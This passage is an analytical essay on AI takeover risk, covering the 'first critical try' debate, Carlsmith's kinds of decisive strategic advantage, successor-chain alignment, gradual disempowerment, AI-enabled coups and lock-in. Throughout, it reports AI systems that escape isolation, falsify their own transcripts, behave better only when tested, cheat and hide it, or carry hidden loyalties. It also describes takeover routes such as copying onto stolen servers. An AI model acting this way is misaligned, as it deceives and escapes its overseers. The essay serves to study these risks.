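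There is little public evidence on security, and it is not encouraging. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at leading AI companies assume China has probably already broken into their systems. His account is second-hand, and assuming a break-in is standard practice in computer security. But Kokotajlo also says that companies avoid stronger measures because these would slow them down. Limits on outgoing traffic do little against insiders, and Mowshowitz notes in *AI #190* (2026) that OpenAI caught an employee planting a physical bug in October 2026.

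Theft and publication affect recovery differently. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, defenders learned of it at the same time as attackers. A government that stole a model would probably keep quiet, so D could be months, and defenders would not know that their buffer had ended. But the government would have little reason to share the model with criminals, and it would need a large number of advanced chips to run it on a large scale.

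Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, before the most dangerous models exist, until their security and risk management are good enough for them to stop later, when stopping matters most (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). OpenAI's pauses in 2026 worked partly because, as far as anyone knows, nobody else had the models it was holding back. Control Room can stop OpenAI's own research models, but not a stolen copy running in another country.

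## The first AI able to take over, and whether lessons from weaker systems carry over

After Z.ai published GLM-5.3, governments and companies could still build defences against it, because people remained far more powerful than the model. The dispute is mainly about an AI over which people would no longer have that advantage. Yudkowsky argues that developers will have to get the first such AI right without ever having tested it in conditions in which it could take over. Many of his critics accept this but disagree with him about how well weaker systems can prepare developers for it.

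### Before and after

Yudkowsky made the argument in the third point of *AGI Ruin*. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, developed it in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It runs roughly as follows:

1. At some level of ability, an AI could kill or permanently disempower everyone if it tried.
2. Below that level, developers can survive their mistakes and learn from them. Above it, a bad enough mistake leaves nobody to learn.
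3. Developers must therefore test their safety methods on AI below that level, and then rely on them above it.
4. The two situations differ in ways that affect how an AI behaves.
5. A method that passed every test may therefore fail the first time it really has to work, and nobody will get to try another.

The book calls the two situations "before" and "after". An AI would not need anyone's permission to cross from "before" to "after". In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that gets onto the internet without authorisation and pays somebody to assemble molecular machines it has designed, or one that hacks enough computers to build something smarter than itself. He doesn't think alignment is beyond human ability. He expects that if people could travel back four years in time after every fatal failure, they would work out within about a century which ideas succeed.

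Most of the disagreement is about step 4. An AI in training never gets a real chance to seize an army, so developers can't reward it for declining. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to *If Anyone Builds It*, gives a stranger example, in which a powerful AI might replace people with puppets that tell it how helpful it is. No training task offers that option, so nobody knows whether an AI would take it.

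A misaligned AI also has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough to take over. The models that OpenAI and Apollo trained not to scheme behaved better when they recognised a test, which gives this worry some experimental support. Yudkowsky expects some faults to be missing from weaker systems altogether, since an AI can't notice a good opportunity to overthrow its developers before it has one. This claim is much harder to check in advance. If abilities grow quickly, several such faults could appear at once.

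### Why "one try" is not enough to cause alarm

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out in 2024 that having only one try need not be frightening. Someone who drinks a bottle of water can't learn from the mistake if the water is fatally poisoned, but hardly anyone worries about this because bottled water is almost never poisoned.

An existential catastrophe is by definition one that people can't recover from, so every existential risk gives them only one try. Saying that this is true of AI therefore adds little without also saying how likely failure is and how much developers can learn beforehand. People sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with Apollo 11, by practising in similar conditions where less is at stake. Carlsmith thinks the real worry is that such practice might not work for AI.

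The danger would continue after a successful first critical try, because developers would probably go on to build stronger systems that could also take over. One reader of Yudkowsky's 2026 essay on irretrievability noted that the risk would then have to fall quickly from one system to the next. Suppose the first system has a 1 in 4 chance of causing disaster, and the risks are independent. If the risk falls to 1 in 5 for the next system, then 1 in 6 and so on, people have a 23% chance of surviving ten systems and a 3% chance of surviving a hundred. If it falls to 1 in 9, then 1 in 16 and so on, their chance of survival stays above 50% however many systems they build. An early success is therefore worth most if people use it to make later systems much safer.

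### Four ways AIs could be able to take over

Carlsmith also asked what would make an attempt critical. He answers with the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which an AI, or a group of AIs, would succeed in taking over if it tried. He describes four kinds.

An AI has a *unilateral* advantage if it could take over without help from any other AI. It might copy itself onto thousands of stolen servers, improve itself and break into military systems faster than anyone could respond. Carlsmith thinks people can prevent this and should try to. No human can conquer the world without the cooperation of many others, and he wants to keep every AI in the same position by spreading power widely and continually improving defences. That would be difficult if one AI started far ahead of the rest or could improve itself very quickly.

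The defences might consist largely of other AIs, however. A government may need one AI to protect its networks, another to supervise systems whose work people can't follow, and others to help run its armed forces. None of these could take over alone, but they would have a *coordination* advantage if they could join forces and would win by doing so. Developers could make this less likely by relying more on ordinary software that people can check, or by keeping AIs from communicating. But in July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another ended up sharing a message board. Carlsmith expects some group of AIs to have a coordination advantage eventually if development continues unabated.

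AIs might also disempower people without agreeing to act together. Suppose a war breaks out and hundreds of AIs separately conclude that this is a good moment to seize money and servers. If people can't recover from so many attempts at once, the AIs have what Carlsmith calls a *short-term correlation* advantage. One attempt could also set off others, by weakening human defences or by leading the remaining AIs to expect a crackdown. Stopping AIs from communicating doesn't prevent such attempts, so he considers this advantage even harder to avoid than one based on coordination. Many agents are also copies of the same model, which makes them likely to respond to an opportunity in the same way.

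With a *long-term correlation* advantage, the attempts could come months or years apart and still add up to a takeover. One AI might escape and copy itself onto servers in one country, and six months later another might do the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. Carlsmith thinks this is easier to avoid than the short-term kind, because people have time to deal with one escape before the next. By the three-times test, people can keep up if D + C for each escape is shorter than the time between escapes.

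Preventing any single AI from becoming all-powerful would not remove the first critical try, because many AIs could still take over together. It could make a takeover less likely, though, since many AIs would have to choose to take part instead of just one. Yudkowsky doubts that this would help for long. He expects superintelligent AIs to negotiate a division of the world that suits all of them, and sees no reason why they would leave anything for people.

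### Learning something and learning enough

Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* the same month, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but said Yudkowsky often confused this with the claim that they can't learn anything from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano expected them to learn a great deal, because researchers could create small versions of alignment failures and try to fix them, much as they do in other fields.

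Samuel Marks, who later worked on the audits of a model with a hidden aim, commented that AIs might try to deceive people before they were any good at it, giving developers some chances to practise. This prediction has held up fairly well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified some of their own transcripts, and investigators noticed. But the investigators may have missed other falsifications, so the case doesn't show that they would catch more skilful deception.

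Christiano also agreed with Yudkowsky that a company can sell useful AI without having solved alignment, so ordinary failures may not force anyone to solve it until it is too late. Christiano thought this made the problem much harder for institutions, but not so much harder for scientists.

The argument started again in May 2026 in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. A reader collected quotations from Christiano, Marks and Carlsmith as examples of what he was attacking. Others replied that the quotations missed his point, because he had not denied that people would learn *something* from weaker systems, only that they would learn *enough*. One compared this to asking whether two artists will sell enough paintings to cover the rent, which can't be answered by saying that selling paintings brings in money.

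Christiano's defenders thought Yudkowsky's earlier writing had made the misunderstanding likely. They also pointed out that his essay gives no way to measure how much learning is enough. The second criticism seems right, and it applies to both sides.

Suppose developers initially think a new AI is as likely as not to be misaligned, and a misaligned AI has a 50% chance of passing their tests. By the formula used earlier for a model that passes every check, a pass reduces the risk of misalignment from 1 in 2 to 1 in 3. The developers have learned something, but not nearly enough to risk everyone's lives on. If a misaligned AI's chance of passing is 5%, the remaining risk is about 5%, and if it is 0.1%, about 0.1%. Someone with Christiano's 2022 view would expect research to make misaligned AIs much less likely to pass. Yudkowsky thinks a misaligned AI that understands whether it is strong enough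 to win could remain likely to pass, however many tests developers run.

### Testing what an AI would do with real power

Carlsmith (2025) returned to this problem in a talk at the University of Texas at Austin, published as *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*. He argues that developers need an AI that will not go rogue even when it has a real chance of succeeding. They can't safely test for this directly, because the only direct test is to give the AI that chance.

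He proposes an indirect approach. Developers would first get an AI to follow instructions in situations where it can't do great harm, and establish that it isn't faking its good behaviour there. They would then study how its behaviour carries over from one kind of safe situation to another, until they could predict this well enough to trust it in dangerous ones. Finally, they would need to give it instructions that rule out seizing power.

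Developers can practise most of this plan. For example, they can train a model on office tasks, predict how it will behave when it controls a simulated bank, and check the prediction. They can also make a model believe it has escaped while it is still in a sealed test. The plan's weakness is that a model that suspects a trick can fake good behaviour and pass every one of these tests, and more capable models are harder to trick.

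### Letting each generation align the next

The reply to *If Anyone Builds It* suggests a way to avoid one enormous jump. Developers would begin with an AI that reliably follows instructions on research projects that take a human expert about 12 months, while people can still check the results. They would ask it to build an AI they could trust with 24-month projects, then ask that one to build the next. No AI would have to align something vastly smarter than itself. As the work became harder to check, more AI labour would also be available to check it.

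It isn't obvious how a weaker AI could judge a stronger one, but the essay suggests two methods. Many 12-month AIs could divide up the work of checking one 24-month AI. They could also test it on problems whose answers they already have but keep hidden from it, such as forecasting events that have since happened.

The first AI in this chain would only have to follow instructions on work similar to its training. It wouldn't need to be trustworthy enough to rule the world, a standard most people probably wouldn't meet, according to the essay. The essay cites models that were trained to follow instructions on a narrow set of tasks, such as answering questions in English, and that often follow them in other languages and in programming too. This is evidence of transfer, though none of those models had anything to gain by pretending to follow instructions.

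Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar plan in their book. They argue that an AI of merely human ability "wouldn't be able to solve the problem either". In their view, solving it would take an AI smarter than humanity's greatest scientists, which nobody should trust before alignment is solved. The essay answers that thousands of year-long research assistants working together might be enough, even if none of them is a genius. It argues that there is no strong reason to expect these assistants to misbehave on the kind of work they were trained to do, unless they are already scheming.

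Readers of the essay objected that the plan starts with an AI that people can trust to do alignment research, even though creating such an AI is a large part of the plan's goal. They also argued that solving one alignment problem may not help much with the next. For example, a model that has stopped inventing facts isn't necessarily better at spotting flattery. Another objection was that an AI capable of a year's original research could probably question why it was doing that research and whether it would prefer to do something else.

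Another reader observed that even a small chance of losing alignment at each step compounds over a chain of steps. Ten doublings would take developers from one-year projects to projects of about a thousand years. If alignment has a 98% chance of surviving each doubling, it has an 82% chance of surviving all ten. If the chance is 90% per doubling, it falls to 35% over all ten.

These figures assume that alignment, once lost, never returns. The essay instead predicts a "basin" in which partly aligned AIs build more fully aligned ones, so that small errors shrink over time. Early mistakes would then be recoverable, and the chain could succeed even if many steps went slightly wrong. But if a misaligned AI passed its aims on to its successor, a single error could be unrecoverable.

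In 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposed a threshold above which models shape the feedback that trains their successors. While people supply that feedback, a misaligned model's fault is confined to that model, and its developer can train another. Once models supply it, the fault can spread to the scores used to train the next model and to the checks people would use to detect the fault.

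That could happen well before any AI could take over, so the process for correcting errors might begin to fail before the first critical try. Developers have already moved in this direction. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the same model proposed repairs to other models, approved the code and looked for cheating. People could still compare the results with their own tests, and would need to keep some tests that the models could not influence.

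### What changed for Christiano

Four years after replying to Yudkowsky, Christiano opened his Hinton Lectures by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He meant that AIs would pursue their own goals and make the decisions that people make now, and that anyone who tried to stop them, including the US president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

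He put the chance of this at "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the true figure would be much lower, because they won't go that fast, but still called the risk "exceptionally high" with realistic policies. He also said that all such numbers are personal judgements, with no mathematical model or historical record to support them.

His estimates at different times are hard to compare. In 2023 he put the overall chance of an AI takeover at 22%. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), in September 2026 he gave a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three. The coin flip applies only to the fastest possible development, so it doesn't show that his overall estimate has risen to 50%.

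Christiano has become more worried about speed. Infobae reports that he cited a Center for AI Safety benchmark of freelance jobs lasting about ten hours. AI systems did fewer than 2% of these jobs acceptably a year earlier, and about 40% by November. He also said that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than in the previous decade.

BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that the board member thinks machine learning research could soon speed up too, because it is similar enough to mathematics, although it is messier and needs more computing power. If AI then improved the systems that do the research, progress could keep accelerating. Within two months he had raised his estimate of the chance of this from 50% to about two thirds, though he considered the data weak. Outsiders can't easily check his reasoning. He said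 that three METR researchers had spent weeks examining private data at Anthropic and reached a similar conclusion but could not publish their results.

Christiano's view of trial and error has changed less. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he says failures so far have done "very small-scale harms", but worries that similar failures in much more powerful systems could be irreversible. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports the same concern from the lectures. Training rewards models for high scores, which encourages them to cheat and then hide it. Christiano asked what would happen if the AI systems of 2028 failed in this way. They might start to see people as the main obstacle, take control of a company, spread across the internet and recruit human allies.

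Christiano uses the July incident as a warning, so he must believe that small failures teach people something about large ones. But he is less impressed by the fixes than his 2022 reply might have suggested. According to Wiblin's summary of the lectures, models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and nobody can yet count on any of the available fixes. Christiano calls them "promising but partial". He also thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, which he helped invent, will probably break down at some point, and he puts the chance that his own organisation's alternative will succeed closer to 10% than 50%.

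Even in 2022, Christiano thought AI might go from having a large effect on the world to transforming it within years, with a real chance that it would take only months. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, judges that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016. This seems mostly right, but timing greatly affects how useful iteration is. Suppose developers need six months to notice a fault in one model, fix it and confirm that the fix works on the next. They could do this six times in three years, but only twice in one year. If AI helps developers build new models faster but doesn't speed up checking old ones as much, they will get through fewer rounds of repair per generation of models.

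Christiano's call to slow down is therefore consistent with his earlier confidence in experiments. He still thinks people can learn by trial and error, but he no longer expects them to have enough time for it unless they deliberately slow down.

### Doubts that the moment will arrive

Some sceptics think the idea of a first critical try is confused. Today's AI systems are already fairly general but still far too weak to overpower humanity, and they improve step by step. They argue that people will therefore get many attempts at aligning general AI before any system is more powerful than everyone else combined. If one eventually did take over, it would be better to call it the last try than the first. They add that widespread use of AI may well be irreversible, but that the same is true of widespread use of electricity.

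This is a good reply to anyone who expects the first general AI to kill everyone. It is less effective against Yudkowsky, who could accept the term "last try" without changing his argument. We can't tell from the number of survivable attempts whether they would prepare people well for a lethal one or whether they all lack whatever makes it lethal.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue instead that the danger comes from power, meaning the ability to change the world, and that intelligence doesn't automatically provide it. Companies and governments adopt new technology slowly and can decide how much control to give it. People also become more capable by using AI themselves. On this view, there need never be an AI that could take over.

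July's events count somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because OpenAI's agents gained access that nobody had decided to give them, though they came nowhere near controlling a country. The argument seems to apply best to a sudden unilateral takeover. It applies less well to the coordination and correlation kinds, since governments could keep control of each AI they use and still come to depend on all of them together.

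Misaligned AIs might also try to take over too early and fail. Several readers of Yudkowsky's essay noted that an AI attempting a takeover may also get only one chance, because people would probably shut it down if it failed. An AI that was unsure of winning might therefore wait, or it might misjudge its strength and give people a clear warning. But one of those readers doubted that a failed attempt would lead to lasting protection, because people would have to defeat every later attempt too.

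Misaligned AIs might also never seek to take over. A model that cheats on a test or misreads its instructions could do a lot of damage without any plan to seize power. If most alignment failures are like this, few will be unrecoverable. Christiano would reply with the conclusion he drew from the Hugging Face incident, that a much more capable cheating model might take control to protect its score.

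### Observations that would separate the positions

Some of this dispute can be tested before anyone builds an AI that could take over. The most useful test would be whether repairs that work on one generation of models still work on the next. A developer could devise a repair on one model, publish a prediction of how well it will work on the next, and then apply it unchanged. If such predictions held up over several generations, including some large jumps in ability, Christiano's optimism of 2022 would look justified. If developers had to invent a new repair after every large jump, Yudkowsky's fourth step would look much stronger.

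Researchers could also test whether a model behaves worse when it thinks it is more likely to succeed, for example by giving it simulated chances to escape with apparent success rates of 1%, 10% and 90%. If its behaviour steadily worsened as the odds improved, that would be direct evidence that tests on weak systems are misleading. No change would be encouraging only if the model believed the simulation was real, which interpretability tools (methods for examining a model's internal activity) might help to establish.

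The successor-chain argument can be tested on a small scale. Researchers could plant a mild fault in a weak model, have that model help train a stronger one, and repeat this several times on tasks where they secretly knew the right answers. The fault might shrink, as the basin idea predicts, or persist, or grow. Even a rough measurement of the loss per step would be better than assuming 98% or 90%.

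Sceptics like Narayanan and Kapoor would expect defenders who use AI to keep pace with attackers who use it. Realistic exercises could test this by setting a single very capable AI against well-defended networks as both sides improve. If the attacking AI gained ground with each new generation, it would be harder to believe that no AI will ever have a unilateral advantage.

The absence of a takeover so far can't settle the matter. Yudkowsky, Christiano and the sceptics all expect that AIs too weak to take over won't do so, and would all have predicted this absence.

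## Slow loss of human control and the locking-in of power

People could lose control permanently even if no AI tries to take it. Over several decades, governments and companies might stop needing human workers, and so stop responding to them, without anyone making a decision that looks disastrous. A small group might also seize power with the help of AIs that follow its orders exactly. Audits that look for disobedient AIs could miss both dangers.

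### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) write in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But they think institutions' dependence on people may matter more. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them, so an institution that treats people badly enough eventually damages itself.

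AI could end this dependence. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complicated ones, but an AI that could do nearly all mental work would compete for those too. A company that insisted on human decisions would lose business to one that didn't, and countries would face similar pressure from their rivals. People would also stop learning skills they expected AI to have, which would make them even less competitive. This could happen without anyone intending it and, unlike in Carlsmith's long-term correlation case, without any AI seeking power.

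In the milder version, people stay rich but lose their influence over what the economy produces. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford necessities. The early stages might look like success. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete.

The argument assumes that AI will become a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost every role, and that anyone who holds back from using it will lose out to competitors. It also assumes that institutions serve people largely because they depend on them. If laws, habits and public officials' sense of duty can mostly keep institutions serving people without that dependence, losing it matters much less.

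### A state that lives on AI taxes

Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on workers' wages and spending. If half the workers went on strike, it could lose up to 40% of its revenue, so it has a strong reason to negotiate. Thirty years later, AI companies pay most of the tax and the workers' share has fallen to 5%. The same strike would now cost the government up to 2.5% of its revenue. Most households also now live on state payments, which gives the government far more leverage over them than they have over it. If AI also runs the police and the army, the government no longer needs officers who might refuse an order.

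Each step in a slow loss of human control could be sensible and popular. For example, taxing AI to support people who have lost their jobs is an obvious response, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it makes citizens depend on the state just as the state stops depending on them.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) accepts this mechanism and still recommends a tax on AI use, provided governments pass it while they still need their citizens. Acting early would make the law easier to pass, but a later government with less to fear from voters could still keep the tax and cut the payments.

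The closest existing cases are rentier states, which live mainly on income from oil or other resources. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman spend heavily on their citizens but give them little political power, which is closer to the milder version of disempowerment. The token-tax paper claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about the latter two. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remains one. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries as far back as 1800 and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian.

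A government that stops needing its citizens' taxes doesn't always stop listening to them, especially if its institutions were strong beforehand. But even oil states, which rely little on taxes, have all needed people to staff their armies and ministries. A state that used AI for those jobs too would be unprecedented.

### Small harms that add up

Ord describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and proposes an accumulative one. On her account, smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses, gradually weaken a society's ability to cope, until a modest shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. For instance, a country might survive an attack on its electricity grid today, but not after a decade in which its people stopped trusting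 official warnings and its emergency services came to rely on the same vulnerable software.

Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a visible collapse, whereas gradual disempowerment could happen in a society that still seems prosperous. If she is right, work on ordinary harms from AI also reduces existential risk, and the people who worry about each have less reason to disagree than they think.

Her hypothesis holds only if the harms reinforce one another faster than people repair them. She leaves open where the critical threshold lies, so it is hard to tell whether a society is approaching it. She also has to answer Bostrom's challenge and explain why the survivors would not rebuild.

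### Seizing power with obedient AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a much faster route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who want to seize a country usually need many others to help, or at least to stand aside. The August 1991 coup in the Soviet Union failed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. AI that could do the work of soldiers, officials and hackers would make such refusals much less of an obstacle.

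A head of state might order that the army's AIs obey him personally. A few employees of an AI company might train a secret loyalty into a model, which could pass it on to later models and eventually to the systems a government uses. A company's leaders could keep its most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AIs to refuse to help with coups and to let outsiders check for hidden loyalties. They also want governments to make sure no one person controls the military's AI.

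A model's secret loyalty could go undetected for a very long time, since even the best automated audits in *AuditBench* missed many planted behaviours. People who found the loyalty before a coup could retrain or replace the model, but once the coup began they might have only hours to respond.

Such a coup needs AI that can replace most human helpers, a small group that controls it, and opponents without comparable AI. The AI must also be obedient, or at least seem so. A leader who gives an AI the means to take over a country has to trust it completely, and if that trust is mistaken, the AI could keep the power for itself.

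### Keeping power for centuries

Past dictatorships have ended because rulers died, made mistakes, or lost wars and revolutions. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how a regime with AGI might avoid these endings. A dominant government would write a constitution and train an AGI to enforce it, then store copies in many places so that no accident could destroy them all. The AIs running the country would change as they learned, so the government would occasionally restart the original AGI and have it check whether those AIs still followed the constitution as intended.

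The philosopher William MacAskill builds on this in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), suggesting that rulers might live indefinitely, perhaps as digital copies. They could also design later generations, probably mostly AIs, to approve of the regime, so it would hardly need to oppress anyone. Eventually, there might be no scientific discoveries left that could upset the balance of power.

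A regime doesn't need all of this from the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their power for only ten years, but use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. Suppose the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in each period. They have about a 35% chance of lasting ten periods, or just over 10,000 years, and will almost certainly lose power in the end. If the risk instead starts at 10% and halves each period, their chance of lasting for ever is about 81%.

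Lock-in requires AI that keeps its aims for a very long time, a regime that no outsider can disrupt, and rulers who want to keep power. MacAskill also assumes that AGI has a reasonable chance of arriving within our lifetimes and will then greatly speed up technological progress. He isn't confident that lock-in will happen, but he thinks the variance in how good the long-run future could be will shrink by about a third this century. He expects most of that reduction to come from causes other than extinction or AI takeover.

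Holden Karnofsky used lock-in to argue that this may be the most important century in history, but he is more doubtful about this part of his case. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, he calls his earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". No institution has had the tools that the argument describes, so there is no historical evidence of how well they would work.

The locked-in arrangement could be a dictatorship, but it could also be a fairly decent constitution with one serious flaw, or a halt to AI that nobody can later lift.

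### When reversal becomes too expensive

The three-times test is harder to apply to a slow loss, because there is no single error from which to measure the times. Each step may be easy to reverse at first but harder to reverse later. If a tax office replaced its staff with AI, it could probably rehire most of them in the first year. Twenty years later, few people would know how to do the work, and the tax rules might have become too complicated for anyone to apply without AI.

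C therefore grows with D. Suppose that people will lose the political power to bring back human staff 20 years after the first replacements, so L is 20 years. Bringing staff back would take one year if begun immediately, plus six months for every year of delay. People must then notice the problem within about 12 years and 8 months, because D + 1 + D/2 must be less than 20. In the roughly seven years after that, they could still order a reversal but could not finish it before L runs out.

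Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the loss of human control by tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with the fraction of major company decisions that AIs make. They would also track how much AIs spend without supervision and how complicated laws have become. These figures would indicate how much influence people have lost, but not whether they could get it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it.

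Governments could measure that second condition with drills. Once a year, a court or tax office might run without AI for a week and record how much work it completed. It would then estimate how long it would take to return fully to human staff. If that estimate rose every year, C would be rising. A country could also work out what share of its revenue, policing and defence still depends on people who could refuse to cooperate.

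Such estimates might overstate the difficulty of reversal if they assumed that each institution had to act alone. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives railway gauges as an example of a choice that is difficult to reverse. A single railway that changed its gauge could no longer exchange trains with its neighbours. But in 1886, after months of preparation, railways across the American South changed gauge by moving one rail on more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days. They could do this because they had agreed to change together. An office, company or country that gave up AI by itself would face the same problem as the single railway, so agreements between rivals could make reversal considerably easier.

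### Would people notice and resist?

Jedlička makes the most developed recent objection to these gradual scenarios. He says Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team describe how harms reinforce one another but leave out the reactions that would slow them. English textile workers, for example, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers that AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising than their predecessors. Countries also differ in their laws and institutions, so they are unlikely to all lose control in the same way at the same time.

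This is a good objection to any forecast of a smooth decline, but a weaker reason to expect people to win. Jedlička himself notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also expects AI to divide societies into hostile camps, possibly before the most powerful systems exist. Strikes and protests are most effective while employers and governments still need people, so late resistance may achieve little.

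Kulveit and colleagues reply that noticing might not be enough, because companies that profit from AI would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that governments may keep responding to visible emergencies, such as a collapsing industry, while the slower loss of human control continues. That seems plausible, since most governments already struggle with slow problems.

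*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and argues that cultural disempowerment makes itself hard to notice, because people judge changes in their culture by values that the culture gave them. If AI gradually changes those values, people may never feel that they have lost anything. This could be true, but it is very hard to test. People's values have always changed, often for the better, and someone who dislikes the new values could always claim that AI had captured everyone else. It would help to know whether people had adopted the new values after hearing good arguments against them, and whether they could still find and discuss those arguments.

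Critics of lock-in can also point out that every past empire and dictatorship has either ended or changed a great deal. MacAskill answers that history could be unpredictable for a long time and still settle, as a roulette ball does. Past rulers could not stop themselves dying or choose what their grandchildren would believe, and AI might remove both limits. His reply makes the historical record weaker evidence than it looks, but a regime with AGI might still be unstable, because its AIs might interpret the constitution in unexpected ways or its leaders might fall out.

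### Could aligned AI restore control?

If developers learn to build AIs that reliably serve their users, those AIs could also help people keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates, which would argue for their users' interests and follow politics and business faster than people can. A delegate might warn its user that a proposed law would weaken elections, then help organise thousands of others to oppose it. That could shorten D and make collective action much easier.

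They still don't think aligning each AI is enough. Competing companies' AIs can each serve their own company faithfully while replacing its staff, until no company needs human workers. Delegates would face the same competition. If a rich company could afford a thousand times as much AI as an ordinary citizen, the citizen's delegate might give excellent advice and still lose. Whoever ran the delegates could also gain the kind of hidden control that Davidson and colleagues worry about.

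People might not choose delegates that protect their independence, either. Being able to replace a delegate is useful only if people want to replace it when it starts to serve them badly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs, or lead them to judge or act against their own values. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for these effects. This problem is different from losing control of a state, and milder, and the study could not follow what happened to the users afterwards. But it resembles the problem with GPT-4o, whose users protested when OpenAI withdrew it.

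## How much risk is acceptable: models with numbers

Two people can agree about how often AI systems will fail and still disagree about whether to keep building them, because one expects people to recover from nearly every failure and the other does not. A short calculation shows how much the chance of recovery matters.

Assume that developers release 20 AI systems in turn, and that each has a 5% chance of failing seriously. Call that chance *f*, and let *u* be the share of serious failures that are unrecoverable. A release then has a chance *fu* of causing a permanent loss, and people have a chance of 1 − *fu* of getting through it. If the releases are independent, the chance of getting through all 20 is (1 − *fu*)^20, so the chance of a permanent loss at some point is:

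1 − (1 − *fu*)^20

| Assumptions | Chance of permanent loss |
| --- | --- |
| 1% of failures are unrecoverable | 1% |
| Half are unrecoverable | 40% |
| Half are unrecoverable, and *f* falls by a fifth at each release | 12% |
| Half are unrecoverable, and *f* falls by a fifth only after a failure that people survive | 38% |

In the first two rows, developers face the same chance of failure at every release. The results differ by a factor of 40 only because the unrecoverable set is larger in the second row.

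The third row is roughly what supporters of iterative deployment hope for. *f* starts at 5% and falls to 4%, then 3.2% and so on, and about two thirds of the total risk comes in the first five releases. The fourth row is much worse because developers learn only from serious failures, and they can expect at most about one of those in 20 releases. Iteration therefore helps a great deal, but only if developers also learn from tests, near misses and minor faults.

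Stronger systems may also make failures harder to recover from. If *u* starts at 1% and grows by a quarter with each release, the growth exactly cancels the learning in the third row, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The total risk is still only about 1%, but by the twentieth release 69% of serious failures would be unrecoverable. The same calculation can't be extended to a thirtieth release, because *u* would exceed 100%.

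Independence is a strong assumption too. There might be an even chance that the developers' methods are sound and no release will ever fail, or that the methods are poor and each release has a 10% chance of failing. The average chance of failure per release is still 5% at the start, but with *u* at one half the total risk is 32% rather than 40%. A long run of successes would also be good evidence that the methods work. But failures can make one another more likely, as in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, which would push the total above 40%.

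### The value of waiting

Anyone about to do something irreversible has a reason to wait if useful information is on its way. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed, for decisions about the environment, that keeping the ability to choose differently later has a value of its own, which they called quasi-option value (Li, 2026, *Metis AI*). Someone who compares only the average costs and benefits of acting today leaves out this value and tends to commit too early.

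For example, suppose a government is deciding whether to let an AI run the country's water supply. There is an 80% chance that the AI is safe, in which case it will be worth £90 billion from the second year onwards. There is a 20% chance that it has a hidden fault that will cost £200 billion over the same period. The first year of use is worth £10 billion either way. In a year, the government will learn from a study whether the fault exists.

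If the government can't remove the AI once it is in place, starting now is worth 10 + 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 200 = £42 billion on average. Waiting for the study is worth more, 0.8 × 90 = £72 billion on average, because the government would then go ahead only if the AI was safe.

If the government could remove the AI after a year at no cost, starting now would be worth £82 billion, which is better than waiting. If the AI couldn't be removed but nobody was doing a study, waiting a year would only lose the first £10 billion. The government gains from waiting only because it can't undo the decision and expects to learn something.

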